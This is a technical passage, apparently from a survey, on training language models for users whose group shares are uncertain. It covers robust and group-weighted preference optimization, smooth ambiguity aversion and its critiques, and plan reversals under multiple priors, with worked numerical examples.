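The weights m_g are fixed and χ is between 0 and 1, so each group keeps (1 − χ) m_g, and only the remaining χ can move to the worst-off group. With fixed weights of 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B and a χ of 0.4, A's total weight is between 0.4 and 0.8, as in the worked example. A compromise between the average and the worst group can therefore be identical to a pure worst-case rule over a smaller set of weights. In the simulations, a higher χ reduced the worst group's loss but increased the average loss.

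Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, limit the weights by their total variation distance from the training shares ŵ:

½ Σ |w_g − ŵ_g| ≤ ρ

If the pool's weights are 0.7 and 0.3 and ρ is 0.3, A's weight can be anything from 0.4 to 1. The developer can easily find the worst weights by moving up to ρ of the total weight from the groups with the lowest losses to the group with the highest. Unlike a KL ball, this set can give weight to a group that is missing from the pool, but the developer would have no comparisons from which to calculate that group's loss.

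Researchers have used a similar restriction for models that take preference weights as input. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes a method for training such a model on the hardest mix of weights, where the mix must follow a Dirichlet distribution.

### Robustness to any shift in preference data

Changing the group weights changes how much each group's comparisons count, but not what its members prefer. Other methods guard against a much wider range of changes. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) presents two methods that consider changes to the whole distribution of comparisons, including the prompts, the pairs of answers and the choices. Neither needs group labels, and each uses a different ambiguity set.

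The KL version allows every distribution within a certain KL divergence of the training data. As with missing groups, the worst case can't give weight to comparisons that are not in the data. In the practical algorithm, a comparison with loss l gets a weight proportional to exp(l / T), where T is a constant. This is much like the weight update for groups, applied to single comparisons. If T is 0.5, a comparison with a loss of 0.9 counts about 2.7 times as much as one with a loss of 0.4.

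The Wasserstein version measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Its set of distributions can therefore include comparisons that nobody made, as long as they are close to real ones, such as the same choice after a slightly different prompt. The set allows large changes to a few comparisons or small changes to many. Xu and colleagues approximate the worst case by adding to the ordinary loss a penalty that is larger when small changes in the examples would strongly affect the loss.

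Either set can be a poor substitute for a range of group shares. A KL ball around the distribution of comparisons needs a radius of 0.19 to let A's share fall from 0.7 to 0.4. A ball that large also contains a distribution that gives no weight to the 17% of comparisons the model fits best, whoever made them. The worst case over the ball is at least as bad as the worst case over the shares, and usually worse. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes more generally that the type of set, as well as its radius, determines which shifts a method protects against.

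Sets of pairwise preference probabilities can also contain combinations that no group shares would produce. Suppose 90% of A and 20% of B prefer the first response in one pair, and the figures are reversed in another. If A's share is between 0.4 and 0.8, support for the first response ranges from 48% to 76% in the first pair and from 34% to 62% in the second. Support is 48% in the first pair only when A's share is 0.4, and it is then 62% in the second. A set that limits each pair separately would also allow 48% and 34% together.

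The extra caution may be worthwhile if the designer also doubts that A's raters are typical of A. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, which uses a KL ball of pairwise preferences, reports that AI judges preferred its robust policy to the ordinary one in five of six summarization tests. A designer who is unsure only about the shares can use a narrower set. Jian and Yang give separate radii to changes in group weights, prompts and preferences, so the designer can set the last two to zero.

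Xu and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on choices made by an automatic reward model, then scored it on five qualities, three of which were not used in training. Both robust methods beat direct preference optimization on all five. They also tested the KL version on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model using standard benchmarks. The KL version raised the instruction-following score from 0.62 to at least 0.72 but lowered the multistep reasoning score from 0.44 to 0.36 or less. Neither test involved groups of people, so neither measured results for the worst-off group.

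### Adapting between the average and the minimum

Training only for the worst-off group ignores what the other groups' rewards could teach the model. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, propose a method that always gives every group some weight. It keeps a running average h_g of each group's past rewards, which lie between 0 and 1, and sets the weights in proportion to

exp((1 − h_g) / 0.1)

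Two groups with running averages of 0.9 and 0.8 get weights of 0.27 and 0.73. If the groups' rewards are nearly equal, the method switches to a plain average.

Srewa and colleagues used GlobalOpinionQA, with countries as groups, and OpinionQA, with American demographic groups. They trained three models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters either to predict the distribution of a group's answers or to rank the answers by popularity. The correct answers were estimates from a model trained on the surveys. Each cell below gives the average score across groups, then the worst group's score, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

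| Test | Trained on the minimum | Trained on the average | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, distributions, Gemma-2-2B | 0.834 / 0.808 | 0.839 / 0.812 | 0.861 / 0.843 |
| Countries, rankings, Gemma-2-2B | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| US groups, distributions, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.856 / 0.811 | 0.859 / 0.824 | 0.872 / 0.841 |
| US groups, rankings, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.499 / 0.285 |

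APPA had the highest average and the highest worst-group score in all six tests on countries. Results on the American data were more mixed. For rankings, training on the minimum scored higher than APPA for the worst-off group with two of the three models. It also had a higher average than APPA, 0.823 against 0.780, when the smallest model predicted distributions.

In the first and third rows, the worst-off group scored lower when the model was trained on the minimum than when it was trained on the average. This could not happen if training had found the best possible policy for that group. Srewa and colleagues suggest that learning may stall when only one group's rewards count at each step. The method also combines rewards question by question, so raising the lowest reward on each question may help a different group each time, which is not the same as raising the lowest group average. Small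 differences, such as 0.808 against 0.812, may also be noise.

Brodkey and colleagues instead aim to bring every group close to the best result that a single fixed policy could achieve for it. Their method doesn't need the group shares, but it requires each user's group memberships when it answers. On the coffee ratings, the worst group's distortion was 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with Nash learning from human feedback, which serves everyone the same mix.

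### Testing under different shares

An experiment that matched the designer's uncertainty would have to train a model without information about each group's share of users, then test it under several possible shares. The tests of max-min training, group robust preference optimization and APPA did not do this. Chakraborty and colleagues varied the make-up of the rater pool, but their average always counted the two groups equally. The averages for APPA likewise count every country equally, whatever its population.

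If researchers publish every group's result, anyone can calculate a policy's value under other shares, because that value is a weighted average of the groups' results. Chakraborty and colleagues compared max-min and pooled training for three pairs of groups at four pool ratios, which gives twelve comparisons. In nine of them, max-min training had a higher win rate for both groups, so it has the higher value whatever the shares. In the other three, pooled training has the higher value only if the first group makes up more than about 80%, 97% or 98% of users, depending on the comparison. With more than two groups, an average and a minimum are not enough for this calculation.

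Xu and colleagues ran a closer test, in which they changed the weights after training. They trained GPT-2 on choices based on a reward that weighted expressing anger at 0.1 and expressing fear at 0.9, then evaluated it with other weights. Direct preference optimization did best near the training weights but got much worse as the weight on anger increased. Both robust methods stayed stable and did better under the shift.

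When the reward is a weighted sum, as in half of these tests, the evaluation has the same formula as V_w for a population in which some people want anger and the rest want fear. But the training choices reflected one blended taste instead of two groups of raters, and the ambiguity sets were not ranges of shares. A direct test on the worked example would train one policy with A's weight fixed at its mean of 0.6, another with the weight allowed to vary between 0.4 and 0.8, and a third with no limits on the weight. It would then compare the three policies at shares inside and outside that range.

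## Smooth ambiguity aversion

The averaging rule uses only the mean of the designer's belief about the weights, and the worst-case rule uses only the set of weights the designer considers plausible. The smooth rule uses the whole belief. A designer who follows it gives up some average value for a policy whose value depends less on the unknown weights.

### Two layers of expectation

Klibanoff and colleagues designed the rule for people who don't know which probabilities are right. In one of their examples, a manager asks several experts how likely a venture is to succeed, and each gives a different number. In the inner layer, the manager calculates the venture's expected utility using each expert's number. In the outer layer, the manager passes each of these values through φ and averages the results, weighting each expert by the probability that this expert is the best informed.

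For a designer, the weight vectors take the place of the experts. The inner layer is V_w, and the outer layer is E_μ[φ(V_w)], the expectation of φ(V_w) under the second-order belief μ.

A designer with a concave φ dislikes mean-preserving spreads, which disperse the possible values without changing their average. Under the averaging rule, Bold is worth 6 whenever A's mean share is 0.6. A designer with a strictly concave φ likes Bold less if A's share is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8 than if it is certain to be 0.6, and less still if there is a 60% chance that all users are in A and a 40% chance that none are.

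Klibanoff and colleagues derived the rule from three main assumptions:

1. People maximize expected utility when they know the odds. This gives a utility function u.
2. They also maximize expected utility when they bet on which odds are right, for instance on whether A's share is 0.8. This gives the belief μ and a second utility function, v.
3. They value an ordinary option by finding the sure amount it would be worth under each candidate probability, and then treating these amounts as the payoffs of a bet on which probability is right.

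The function φ converts u-values into v-values, and it is concave exactly when v is more risk averse than u. Ambiguity aversion in this model therefore means being more cautious when unsure which odds are right than when facing a draw with known odds. For example, someone might guess that an expert has a 20% chance of being the best informed, but trust that figure less than a 20% chance in a lottery.

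The model separates ambiguity from the attitude towards it, which Klibanoff and colleagues consider a major advantage. The belief μ describes what people know, and φ describes how much they dislike not knowing more. The designer can therefore keep μ fixed and change only φ, whereas under the worst-case rule a wider set of weights can reflect either less information or more caution. Klibanoff and colleagues proved that if two people share u and μ, the first is more ambiguity averse exactly when the first person's φ is a concave function of the second's.

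### The exponential form

A convenient choice is

φ(x) = −exp(−a x)

where a is a positive number that measures ambiguity aversion (and not group A's share). Klibanoff and colleagues measure ambiguity aversion at a value x by −φ″(x)/φ′(x), which for this function is a at every x. They also showed that a person's choices are unaffected by adding a constant to the utility of every outcome only if φ is linear or exponential.

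With the exponential form, the ranking doesn't depend on where the reward scale has its zero, but with other functions it can. If φ is the logarithm, for example, Bold is as good as a guaranteed reward of √(4 × 8), or 5.66, and Compromise is as good as a guaranteed √(5.2 × 6.4), or 5.77. If we add 10 points to everybody's rewards, these values become 15.87 for Bold and 15.79 for Compromise, so the ranking reverses.

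The certainty equivalent c is the sure value that the designer ranks equal to the uncertain one, so it satisfies

−exp(−a c) = −Σ μ(w) exp(−a V_w)

Taking logarithms gives

c = −(1/a) log Σ μ(w) exp(−a V_w)

If a policy is equally likely to be worth m − d or m + d, the sum equals exp(−a m) × cosh(a d), where cosh(z) is the average of exp(z) and exp(−z). The certainty equivalents in the worked example are therefore

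Bold: 6 − log cosh(2a) / a

Compromise: 5.8 − log cosh(0.6a) / a

and 4.5 for Cautious, whose value doesn't depend on the share.

For small a, expanding the exponential and the logarithm gives a simpler formula:

c ≈ mean of V_w − (a/2) × variance of V_w

The variance is 4 for Bold and 0.36 for Compromise.

| a | Bold, exact | Bold, variance formula | Compromise, exact | Compromise, variance formula |
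|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 5.80 | 5.80 |
| 0.05 | 5.90 | 5.90 | 5.79 | 5.79 |
| 0.5 | 5.13 | 5.00 | 5.71 | 5.71 |
| 2 | 4.35 | 2.00 | 5.50 | 5.44 |
| 10 | 4.07 | −14.00 | 5.27 | 4.00 |

The choice switches from Bold to Compromise near a = 0.11, where both are worth about 5.78. The variance formula gives this point accurately but fails when a is large. At a = 2 it gives Bold a value of 2, although Bold is worth at least 4 under either share. When a is above about 7.2, it ranks Cautious above Compromise, even though Compromise is better under both shares. Because φ is increasing, the exact rule never ranks an option above one that is better under both shares.

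As a approaches zero, the certainty equivalent approaches the mean, and the designer follows the averaging rule. If a policy's lowest value has probability p under μ, the certainty equivalent lies between that value and that value plus log(1/p) / a. As a grows, it therefore approaches the policy's worst case among the weights to which μ gives positive probability. This worst case is 4 for Bold and 5.2 for Compromise, so the designer never chooses Cautious in the example, however averse the designer is.

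This changes if μ gives some probability to every share. Under the Dirichlet belief with parameters 3 and 2, which has the same mean and variance, the worst-case limit selects Cautious. But the smooth rule selects Cautious only when a exceeds about 17.5, because the shares at which Cautious beats Compromise are so unlikely. The switch from Bold to Compromise stays near 0.11. A designer using the worst-case rule has to decide whether to include a share of 0.05 in the set, whereas one using the smooth rule can include it with a small probability.

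### An adversary who pays for distortion

The exponential rule is also a worst-case rule of a different kind. Imagine an adversary who replaces the belief μ with another belief ν to make a policy look bad, but has to pay for the change in proportion to the KL divergence between them. The certainty equivalent is the lowest total that the adversary can achieve:

c = min over ν: Σ ν(w) V_w + (1/a) KL(ν ‖ μ)

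To prove this, let Z be the sum Σ μ(w) exp(−a V_w), and define a tilted belief

ν*(w) = μ(w) exp(−a V_w) / Z

which shifts probability towards weights under which the policy does badly. Substituting this definition into the divergence of any belief ν from ν* gives

KL(ν ‖ ν*) = KL(ν ‖ μ) + a Σ ν(w) V_w + log Z

Dividing by a and rearranging,

Σ ν(w) V_w + (1/a) KL(ν ‖ μ) = −(1/a) log Z + (1/a) KL(ν ‖ ν*)

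The left side is the adversary's total. The first term on the right is the certainty equivalent c, which the adversary can't affect. The second term is never negative and is zero only if ν equals ν*, so the adversary minimizes the total by choosing ν*, and the minimum is c.

When a is 2, the adversary facing Bold raises the probability of the low share from 0.5 to 0.9997. This lowers Bold's expected value to almost 4, and the divergence penalty of 0.35 raises the total to 4.35. A larger a reduces the penalty for a given distortion, but the adversary still can't use a share that μ rules out, because the divergence would be infinite.

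A developer can also use the tilted belief to train a policy under the smooth rule. A small change in the policy changes c by the average change in V_w under ν*. The developer can therefore calculate ν* for the current policy, train for a while with the mean weights under ν*, and repeat. Suppose training omits the usual KL penalty on the policy and can produce any mixture of Bold and Compromise. The best mixture still shifts gradually from Bold to Compromise as a increases. It is entirely Bold when a is below 0.07, 60% Bold at a = 0.1, and entirely Compromise when a is above 0.24.

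If a designer applies the exponential function to the group rewards instead of V_w, the rule penalizes differences between groups even when the shares are known. For example, if A's share is known to be 0.6 and a is 2, this version values Bold at 0.46, Compromise at 4.46 and Cautious at 4.5, so it selects Cautious. The smooth rule values Bold at 6 because the weights are known.

Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, add similar measures of risk to Nash learning from human feedback. Their framework can apply these measures to differences between rater groups, but their main analysis applies them to the opposing policy's responses. They report better safety scores with no statistically significant loss in win rate, but they did not test the measures on uncertainty about the groups' shares.

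### The same formula for uncertain rewards

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues obtained the exponential form for a different unknown in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*. They suppose that a developer has a probability distribution over how good a response is, for example from training several reward models. An adversary may distort this distribution at a KL cost, and the resulting effective reward is

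−β log E[exp(−r / β)]

which is the certainty equivalent above with 1/β in place of a. Three common ways to combine reward models follow from it. A very large β gives their mean, and a β near zero gives their minimum. If the rewards have a normal distribution, the formula is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, so subtracting a multiple of the variance is correct in that case.

Hahami and colleagues illustrate the weakness of the variance penalty with ten reward models, eight of which give a suspicious response a high score and two a low one. When β is small, the penalty pushes the effective reward below the lowest of the ten scores. They still recommend the variance formula for small sets of reward models, because it is hard to estimate anything more detailed from so few. With five models, even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%. A designer who has written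 down a belief about population shares doesn't have this estimation problem and can use the exact formula.

Their result supports the form of the rule but doesn't test it on population weights, because the uncertainty they study is about rewards. The designer in the worked example knows every group's reward exactly and is unsure only how many people are in each group. Uncertain rewards may also vary separately from one response to the next, whereas the same unknown shares apply to every response. Applying caution prompt by prompt, with a separate penalty on each response, would miss cases where a response that favors A offsets one that favors B.

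### Choosing the degree of aversion

Neither the axioms nor the data determine the value of a. *CurveRL* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for reasoning, argues that the choice among such exponential objectives reflects the designer's attitude to risk, and that researchers have not agreed on the best one.

A designer can find their own a by deciding what guaranteed value would be as good as a policy that is equally likely to be worth 4 or 8 because of the unknown share. An answer of 5.8 implies an a of about 0.10, 5.5 implies about 0.26, and 5 implies about 0.61. To choose between Bold and Compromise, the designer only has to decide whether the answer is above or below 5.78. Asking about several other pairs of values would show whether one exponential function fits all the answers.

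The adversary's tilted belief is a second check on the choice of a. For Bold, it gives the low share a probability of 0.61 at a = 0.11, which a sensible colleague might well believe, and 0.9997 at a = 2. A designer who finds the latter belief absurd has a reason to choose a smaller a.

Hahami and colleagues instead set β equal to the strength of the usual KL penalty on the policy. This avoids choosing β separately, but they acknowledge that the two numbers have different roles and need not be equal. The link would be even harder to justify for population weights, because how far training may move a model from its starting point has no obvious connection with how cautious its designer should be about who the users are.

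Any value of a also depends on the reward scale. If we rescale the rewards from 0–10 to 0–100, we have to divide a by 10 to keep the same choices. An estimate of a from $100 bets on urns therefore can't be applied to group rewards until someone decides how many reward points a dollar is worth. Even then, it is unclear whether people's ambiguity aversion carries over from one kind of decision to another, a question central to a dispute about the model's foundations.

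### Epstein's first experiment

Epstein (2010), in *A Paradox for the "Smooth Ambiguity" Model of Preference*, starts with an urn of three balls. One has the label r, and each of the other two has either the label b or the label g, in an unknown mix. Someone draws a ball from this urn, and its label determines the contents of a second urn:

- r: one red, one blue and one green ball
- b: one red and two blue balls
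- g: one red and two green balls

Someone then draws a ball from the second urn. You can bet on its color or on the label from the first urn.

For colors, people would probably choose as in Ellsberg's three-color example, preferring "red" to "blue", but "blue or green" to "red or green". Epstein argues that the same people would make matching choices for labels, preferring r to b, but "b or g" to "r or g". The smooth model seems to rule out these label choices, because a bet on the label is a bet on which probabilities govern the colors, and the model's second assumption requires people to maximize expected utility for such bets. Epstein adds that, if anything, people should be more cautious about the labels, because they know that the chance of drawing blue is at least 1/9 but know nothing about how many balls have the label b.

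A variation challenges the model's separation of ambiguity from attitude toward ambiguity. In both scenarios, the first urn has 90 balls, of which 30 have the label r. In the second scenario, you also learn that each of the other two labels, one of which is blue, is on at least 20 balls. A bet on blue should then seem less ambiguous and therefore more attractive. But the three labels are equally likely in both scenarios by symmetry, so μ is the same. If u and φ also stay the same, the value of the bet can't change. The model can explain the difference only if φ changes, but φ is supposed to be a fixed trait of the person. Epstein concludes that it is unjustified to measure φ in urn experiments and then use it in, say, a model of the stock market, as several finance researchers had done.

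Epstein also imagines that someone announces the true odds for the first urn, which match μ. Nothing is then ambiguous, but the model still predicts the same cautious choices. Those choices would now come from a failure to combine two stages of known odds, which is arguably a mistake.

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012) reply in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model* that Epstein left out the most important fact, which is how many balls in the first urn have each label. They use a version with six balls, two of them labeled r, and let μ be a belief about the other four.

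| Balls with label b | Chance of drawing label b | Chance of drawing blue |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6/9 | 5/9 |
| 3 | 4.5/9 | 4/9 |
| 2 | 3/9 | 3/9 |
| 1 | 1.5/9 | 2/9 |
| 0 | 0 | 1/9 |

The chances of r and of red are always 3/9. If μ treats b and g symmetrically, the chances of b and of blue also average 3/9, but they vary. A strictly concave φ therefore makes people prefer r to b and red to blue. The preference for r over b is stronger, as Epstein thought it should be, because the chance of b varies more than the chance of blue.

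This also explains the variation. Learning that at least one ball is labeled b and at least one is labeled g rules out the first and last rows. This changes only μ, and the narrower spread makes a bet on blue more valuable. If people learn exactly how many balls have each label, μ puts all its probability on one row and they go back to maximizing expected utility, so they make no mistake when the odds are known.

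Epstein had anticipated that defenders might enlarge the description of the problem in this way, and objected that if the first urn exists only in somebody's mind, no observation could show that the second assumption is false. Klibanoff and colleagues answer that a model can be testable in some settings without being testable in all. They also argue that the description should include all the relevant information people have, a principle modelers can apply before they see anyone's choices.

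The reply answers the examples, but it leaves the designer to decide which uncertainties belong in which layer. Consider three reasons for giving A's shares of 0.4 and 0.8 an even chance:

| Basis for the even chance | What goes in the outer layer | Value of a at which Compromise overtakes Bold |
|---|---|---|
| Many similar launches, half with each share | nothing | never |
| The chance of the low share is either 20% or 80%, and both seem equally likely | that chance | about 0.31 |
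| No information to favor either share | the share itself | about 0.11 |

The mean share is 0.6 in every case. In the first case, the designer knows the odds of each share, so the smooth rule values Bold at its mean of 6. A designer who always put the share in the outer layer would be as cautious with a long record of launches as with none. A measured value of a is therefore useful only if the designer divides the uncertainty between the layers in the same way as in the setting where a was measured.

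### Epstein's second experiment

Epstein's second example has two urns, each with 50 red and blue balls in unknown proportions. People who have never been in contact filled them. By symmetry, you would probably be indifferent between betting on red from the first urn and betting on red from the second. Epstein finds it natural to be indifferent also between either bet and a coin flip that decides which one you get, because bets on unrelated urns do not hedge each other.

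Another bet wins on blue from the first urn. A coin flip between red and blue from that urn wins half of the time, whatever the urn contains, while a coin flip between blue from the first urn and red from the second has an unknown chance of winning. An ambiguity-averse person should prefer the coin flip with the known chance. Maxmin allows both this preference and indifference to mixing the two bets on red, but Epstein proved that the smooth model can't combine them when φ is concave.

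Klibanoff and colleagues accept the preference and reject the indifference. They compare mixing the bets on red to spreading money over independent investments. Suppose each urn is equally likely to have 20% or 80% red balls. A single bet on red then has a 20% or 80% chance of winning. The mixture's chance is 20% only if both urns are unfavorable, which happens a quarter of the time. Half of the time it is 50%. The mixture has the same average chance as a single bet, but its chance varies less. Maxmin rates the mixture no higher than a single bet because its lowest chance is still 20%. Klibanoff and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment that found that ambiguity-averse people tend to prefer the mixture.

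The same disagreement arises when a company serves several markets. Suppose it releases one model in two equally large markets, each like the worked example, and A's share in one reveals nothing about its share in the other. With the exponential φ, halving the exposure to each unknown has the same effect as halving a, so the designer prefers Bold until a reaches about 0.22 instead of 0.11. With ten such markets, the threshold is about 1.1. A worst-case designer who considers a share of 0.4 plausible in every market at once still values Bold at 4, however many there are. The smooth rule seems more sensible here if the unknowns are independent. But if the company recruited all its raters through the same platform, A's members may have been keener to join in every market, and serving more markets would then reduce the uncertainty much less.

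### Whether anyone can observe the weights

Epstein had also pointed out that choices among ordinary options do not determine μ and φ uniquely. Klibanoff and colleagues had used bets on the true probabilities to find them. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, remove the need for such bets by assuming that the candidate probabilities are identifiable. Formally, there must be a function k that assigns a candidate probability to every complete description ω of the facts, such that for each candidate p

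p({ω : k(ω) = p}) = 1

If p is the right probability, the facts will almost surely show it. An urn meets this condition if somebody opens it after the draw and counts the balls.

Denti and Pomatto's main axiom uses only events for which a person's preferences satisfy the sure-thing principle. If you prefer one option to another conditional on each of these events, then mixing both options with any third one, in the same proportions, must not reverse your preference. They proved that this axiom and five more standard ones are equivalent to the smooth rule with identifiable probabilities. Unless φ is linear, choices determine μ uniquely, and they determine φ once the utility scale is fixed. For maxmin, the supplement to *Model and Predictive Uncertainty* shows that identifiability is not enough to separate ambiguity from the attitude towards it.

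They also give an equivalent description that suits the designer's problem. The decision maker has a single probability for each event, plus a list of facts that would have to be known before they could rely on it. In the worked example, the probability that a random user belongs to A is 0.6, and the missing fact is A's share. (Strictly, the theorem requires a belief that gives no single weight vector a positive probability, so a Dirichlet belief qualifies but the two-point belief only approximates one that does.)

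This makes calibration more defensible, since an observer could in principle work out a designer's φ from enough choices, though the designer's φ might still differ in another setting. Denti and Pomatto also warn that the model requires people to know which facts would resolve their uncertainty, and they may not know this for an unfamiliar problem such as climate change. They suggest that maxmin could be less demanding in such cases.

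Population shares often meet the identifiability condition. If the groups are age bands or countries and the users already exist, a complete count would reveal the exact weights. A random survey of 1,000 people would easily distinguish a share of 0.4 from one of 0.8. If the product has no users yet, the company can count them after the launch, because the condition doesn't require anyone to know the weights before choosing a policy. A designer who plans to revise the policy after such a count has another problem, since smooth preferences allow consistent plans over time in fewer cases than one might expect (Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko, 2022).

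The condition is harder to meet when the choice of policy affects who becomes a user. If Bold attracts A's members and drives B's away, there is no single share to discover. The designer would have to form a belief about how the user population responds to each policy, and after launch the company would observe only the response to the policy it chose.

Even in a fixed population, anonymous comparisons may not reveal the shares of groups that differ only in taste, as in Kim and colleagues' two imaginary populations. A survey that asks people for their complete rankings would reveal those shares.

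Weights that express how much each group ought to count do not meet the condition. No later count could show that A should have had weight 0.4 instead of 0.8. A belief μ over such weights represents how confident the designer is in different moral views. Denti and Pomatto consider second-order beliefs of this general kind problematic because it is hard to see what evidence could reveal them, and because someone who is unsure of their beliefs may be just as unsure of their confidence in those beliefs.

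## Is it rational to be averse to ambiguity?

The worst-case rule and the smooth rule both allow choices that violate Savage's sure-thing principle, such as the common choices in Ellsberg's urn experiments. Defenders of these rules see such choices as a reasonable response to missing information. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) argue in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* that anyone who accepts these choices as rational must also accept behavior that most economists would call absurd. This behavior arises when people learn something between making a plan and carrying it out.

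### Reversed plans and unwanted information

The three-color urn has 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. You bet on red or black before someone draws a ball. If the ball is yellow, you win $100 whichever color you chose. Otherwise, you win $100 only if the ball is the color you bet on. So you are choosing between "black or yellow" and "red or yellow".

If you follow the worst-case rule and consider every proportion plausible, you make the common choice, "black or yellow", and plan to bet on black.

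Before you place the bet, someone looks at the ball and truthfully tells you that it isn't yellow. You update every prior in your set. If the urn has n black balls, the chance of red is now 30 / (30 + n) and the chance of black is n / (30 + n). Since n can be anything from 0 to 60, red's chance lies between 1/3 and 1, and black's between 0 and 2/3.

| Bet | Lowest chance of winning before the announcement | Lowest chance after "not yellow" |
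|---|---|---|
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1/3 |

You now prefer red. If the ball had been yellow, you would have won either way, so you abandon your plan in the only case where your choice matters. This can't happen to a Bayesian. For example, a Bayesian who expects 35 black balls on average prefers black before the announcement, by 60 winning balls to 55, and still prefers it afterwards, by 35 to 30.

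Al-Najjar and Weinstein next consider people who foresee the reversal. If you know you will switch to red, hearing the announcement amounts to exchanging "black or yellow" for "red or yellow". You value the first at $67 and the second at $33, so you would pay up to $33 not to hear it. A Bayesian would never pay to avoid free, accurate information that affects nothing except their own choice.

### A partial survey of users

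A designer can be in the same position. Suppose a company knows from its contracts that a third of its future users are teachers. The others will be students or parents, in unknown proportions, and nobody belongs to two groups. The company has two finished policies, Detailed and Simple, and can't randomize between them.

| Policy | Reward for teachers | Reward for students | Reward for parents | Lowest value for all users | Lowest value for users who aren't parents |
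|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Simple | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.67 | 0 |

When applied to all users, the worst-case rule selects Simple. Now suppose that a survey question at sign-up identifies the parents but doesn't separate teachers from students. The designer must choose a policy for the other users before launch. Teachers make up between a third and all of these users, so the rule selects Detailed when applied to them alone. Parents get a reward of 10 under either policy, so the question can't help them. A designer who foresaw the switch from Simple to Detailed would give up as much as 3.33 reward points to avoid asking the question.

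An important difference from the urn is that the parents still exist and still use the model after the survey, whereas winning on yellow is no longer possible once you know the ball isn't yellow. A designer who wants to serve the whole population can therefore reasonably keep choosing by the value for all users, which favors Simple before and after the survey. The reversal comes from applying a worst-case rule to part of the population and ignoring the rest. This argument fails if the three colors stand for three possible user populations, only one of which is real.

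### Sunk costs and beliefs

You could also avoid the reversal in the urn by sticking to your plan and betting on black. But suppose another person faces the same urn and would win nothing on yellow. They plan to bet on red, since red's chance is 1/3 and black's might be 0. After the announcement, you both have the same evidence and the same choice between red and black for the same prize. If you both keep to your plans, you bet on black and they bet on red, and the only difference between you is a prize for yellow that neither of you can win any more.

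Al-Najjar and Weinstein regard this as sensitivity to sunk costs. Economists usually advise people to ignore what they have already spent or missed when it does not affect what they can still get.

*Updating Preferences with Multiple Priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) gives updating rules under which people do keep to their plans. These rules update only some of the priors, chosen according to the plan. For example, if you planned to bet on black, you could discard every prior with fewer than 30 black balls. Black's lowest chance is then 1/2 and red's is 1/3, so you still bet on black. The person who planned to bet on red has no reason to discard any priors.

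The two of you now have different sets of priors, although you have seen the same evidence. This leads Al-Najjar and Weinstein to doubt that such sets are beliefs. Economists expect a belief to depend on evidence and to be useful for predicting other decisions by the same person. A set that depends on which prizes were on offer meets neither expectation. The same doubt applies to a designer's set of plausible weights, because a set that the designer has to trim to protect an earlier plan no longer describes the evidence.

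### Commitment and the trade-off between principles

Siniscalchi (2009) replied in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* that refusing information is less strange than it looks. The reply assumes that people predict what they will do at each later stage and choose the best plan among those they will actually follow. For such people, information is valuable in itself but can undermine their commitment to a plan. In the urn example, you would not mind the announcement if you could first bind yourself to bet on black, because your chance of winning would still be 2/3. The $33 is what you pay to be unable to change your mind. People also restrict their own later choices in ordinary life, for instance when they put savings in an account that they can't easily withdraw from.

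*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) states the condition more generally. Free information can't lower the value a person can guarantee if they can follow the policy of doing the same thing whatever they learn, but it can if they have to act on what they learn. The paper also cites an older result by Schlee that, under a weak condition, perfect information never has a negative value. In the urn example, someone who is told the exact color of the ball always wins, so only partial information, such as "not yellow", causes the problem.

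Siniscalchi attributes the behavior that Al-Najjar and Weinstein criticize to unavoidable trade-offs. In the urn example, we might want to be free to make Ellsberg's choices, to carry out our plans, and to base later choices only on what can still happen, but nobody can have all three. Bayesians give up Ellsberg's choices. People who stick to "black or yellow" let a prize they can no longer win affect their choice. People who plan with foresight accept that they wouldn't carry out some of the plans they like best.

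This explains why the problem arises but doesn't show that ambiguity aversion is worth its drawbacks. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think a person who knowingly pays to stay ignorant is still behaving absurdly. But the Bayesian alternative requires a precise belief that the evidence may not support.

### Models that prevent reversals

Mukerji (2009), in *Foundations of Ambiguity and Economic Modelling*, replies that many of the criticisms do not apply to newer models of ambiguity aversion. Recursive models work backward from the last stage, so each earlier choice takes account of how the person will value things later. These models have versions for sets of priors and for the smooth rule.

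The version for sets comes from *Recursive Multiple-Priors* by Epstein and Schneider (2003). It requires the set to be rectangular, which means that we can combine any probabilities that the set allows for the possible announcements with any probabilities that it allows after each announcement, and the result must also be in the set. The lowest expected value of an act f then splits into two stages:

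min E_P[f] = min over m: Σ m(S) × min E_P[f | S]

Here P ranges over the priors in the set, S over the possible announcements, and m over the probabilities the set allows for those announcements. A person who minimizes at each stage gets the same answer as one who minimizes over the whole problem at once, so they never reverse their plans.

In the set we used for the urn, the chance of yellow ranges from 0 to 2/3, and the chance of red after "not yellow" ranges from 1/3 to 1. The set isn't rectangular because it contains only the combinations that keep the overall chance of red at 1/3. A rectangular set must contain every combination of these chances. In one that our set leaves out, the chance of yellow is 2/3 and the chance of red after "not yellow" is 1/3, so the overall chance of red is (1 − 2/3) × 1/3, or 1/9. In another, yellow is impossible and red is certain.

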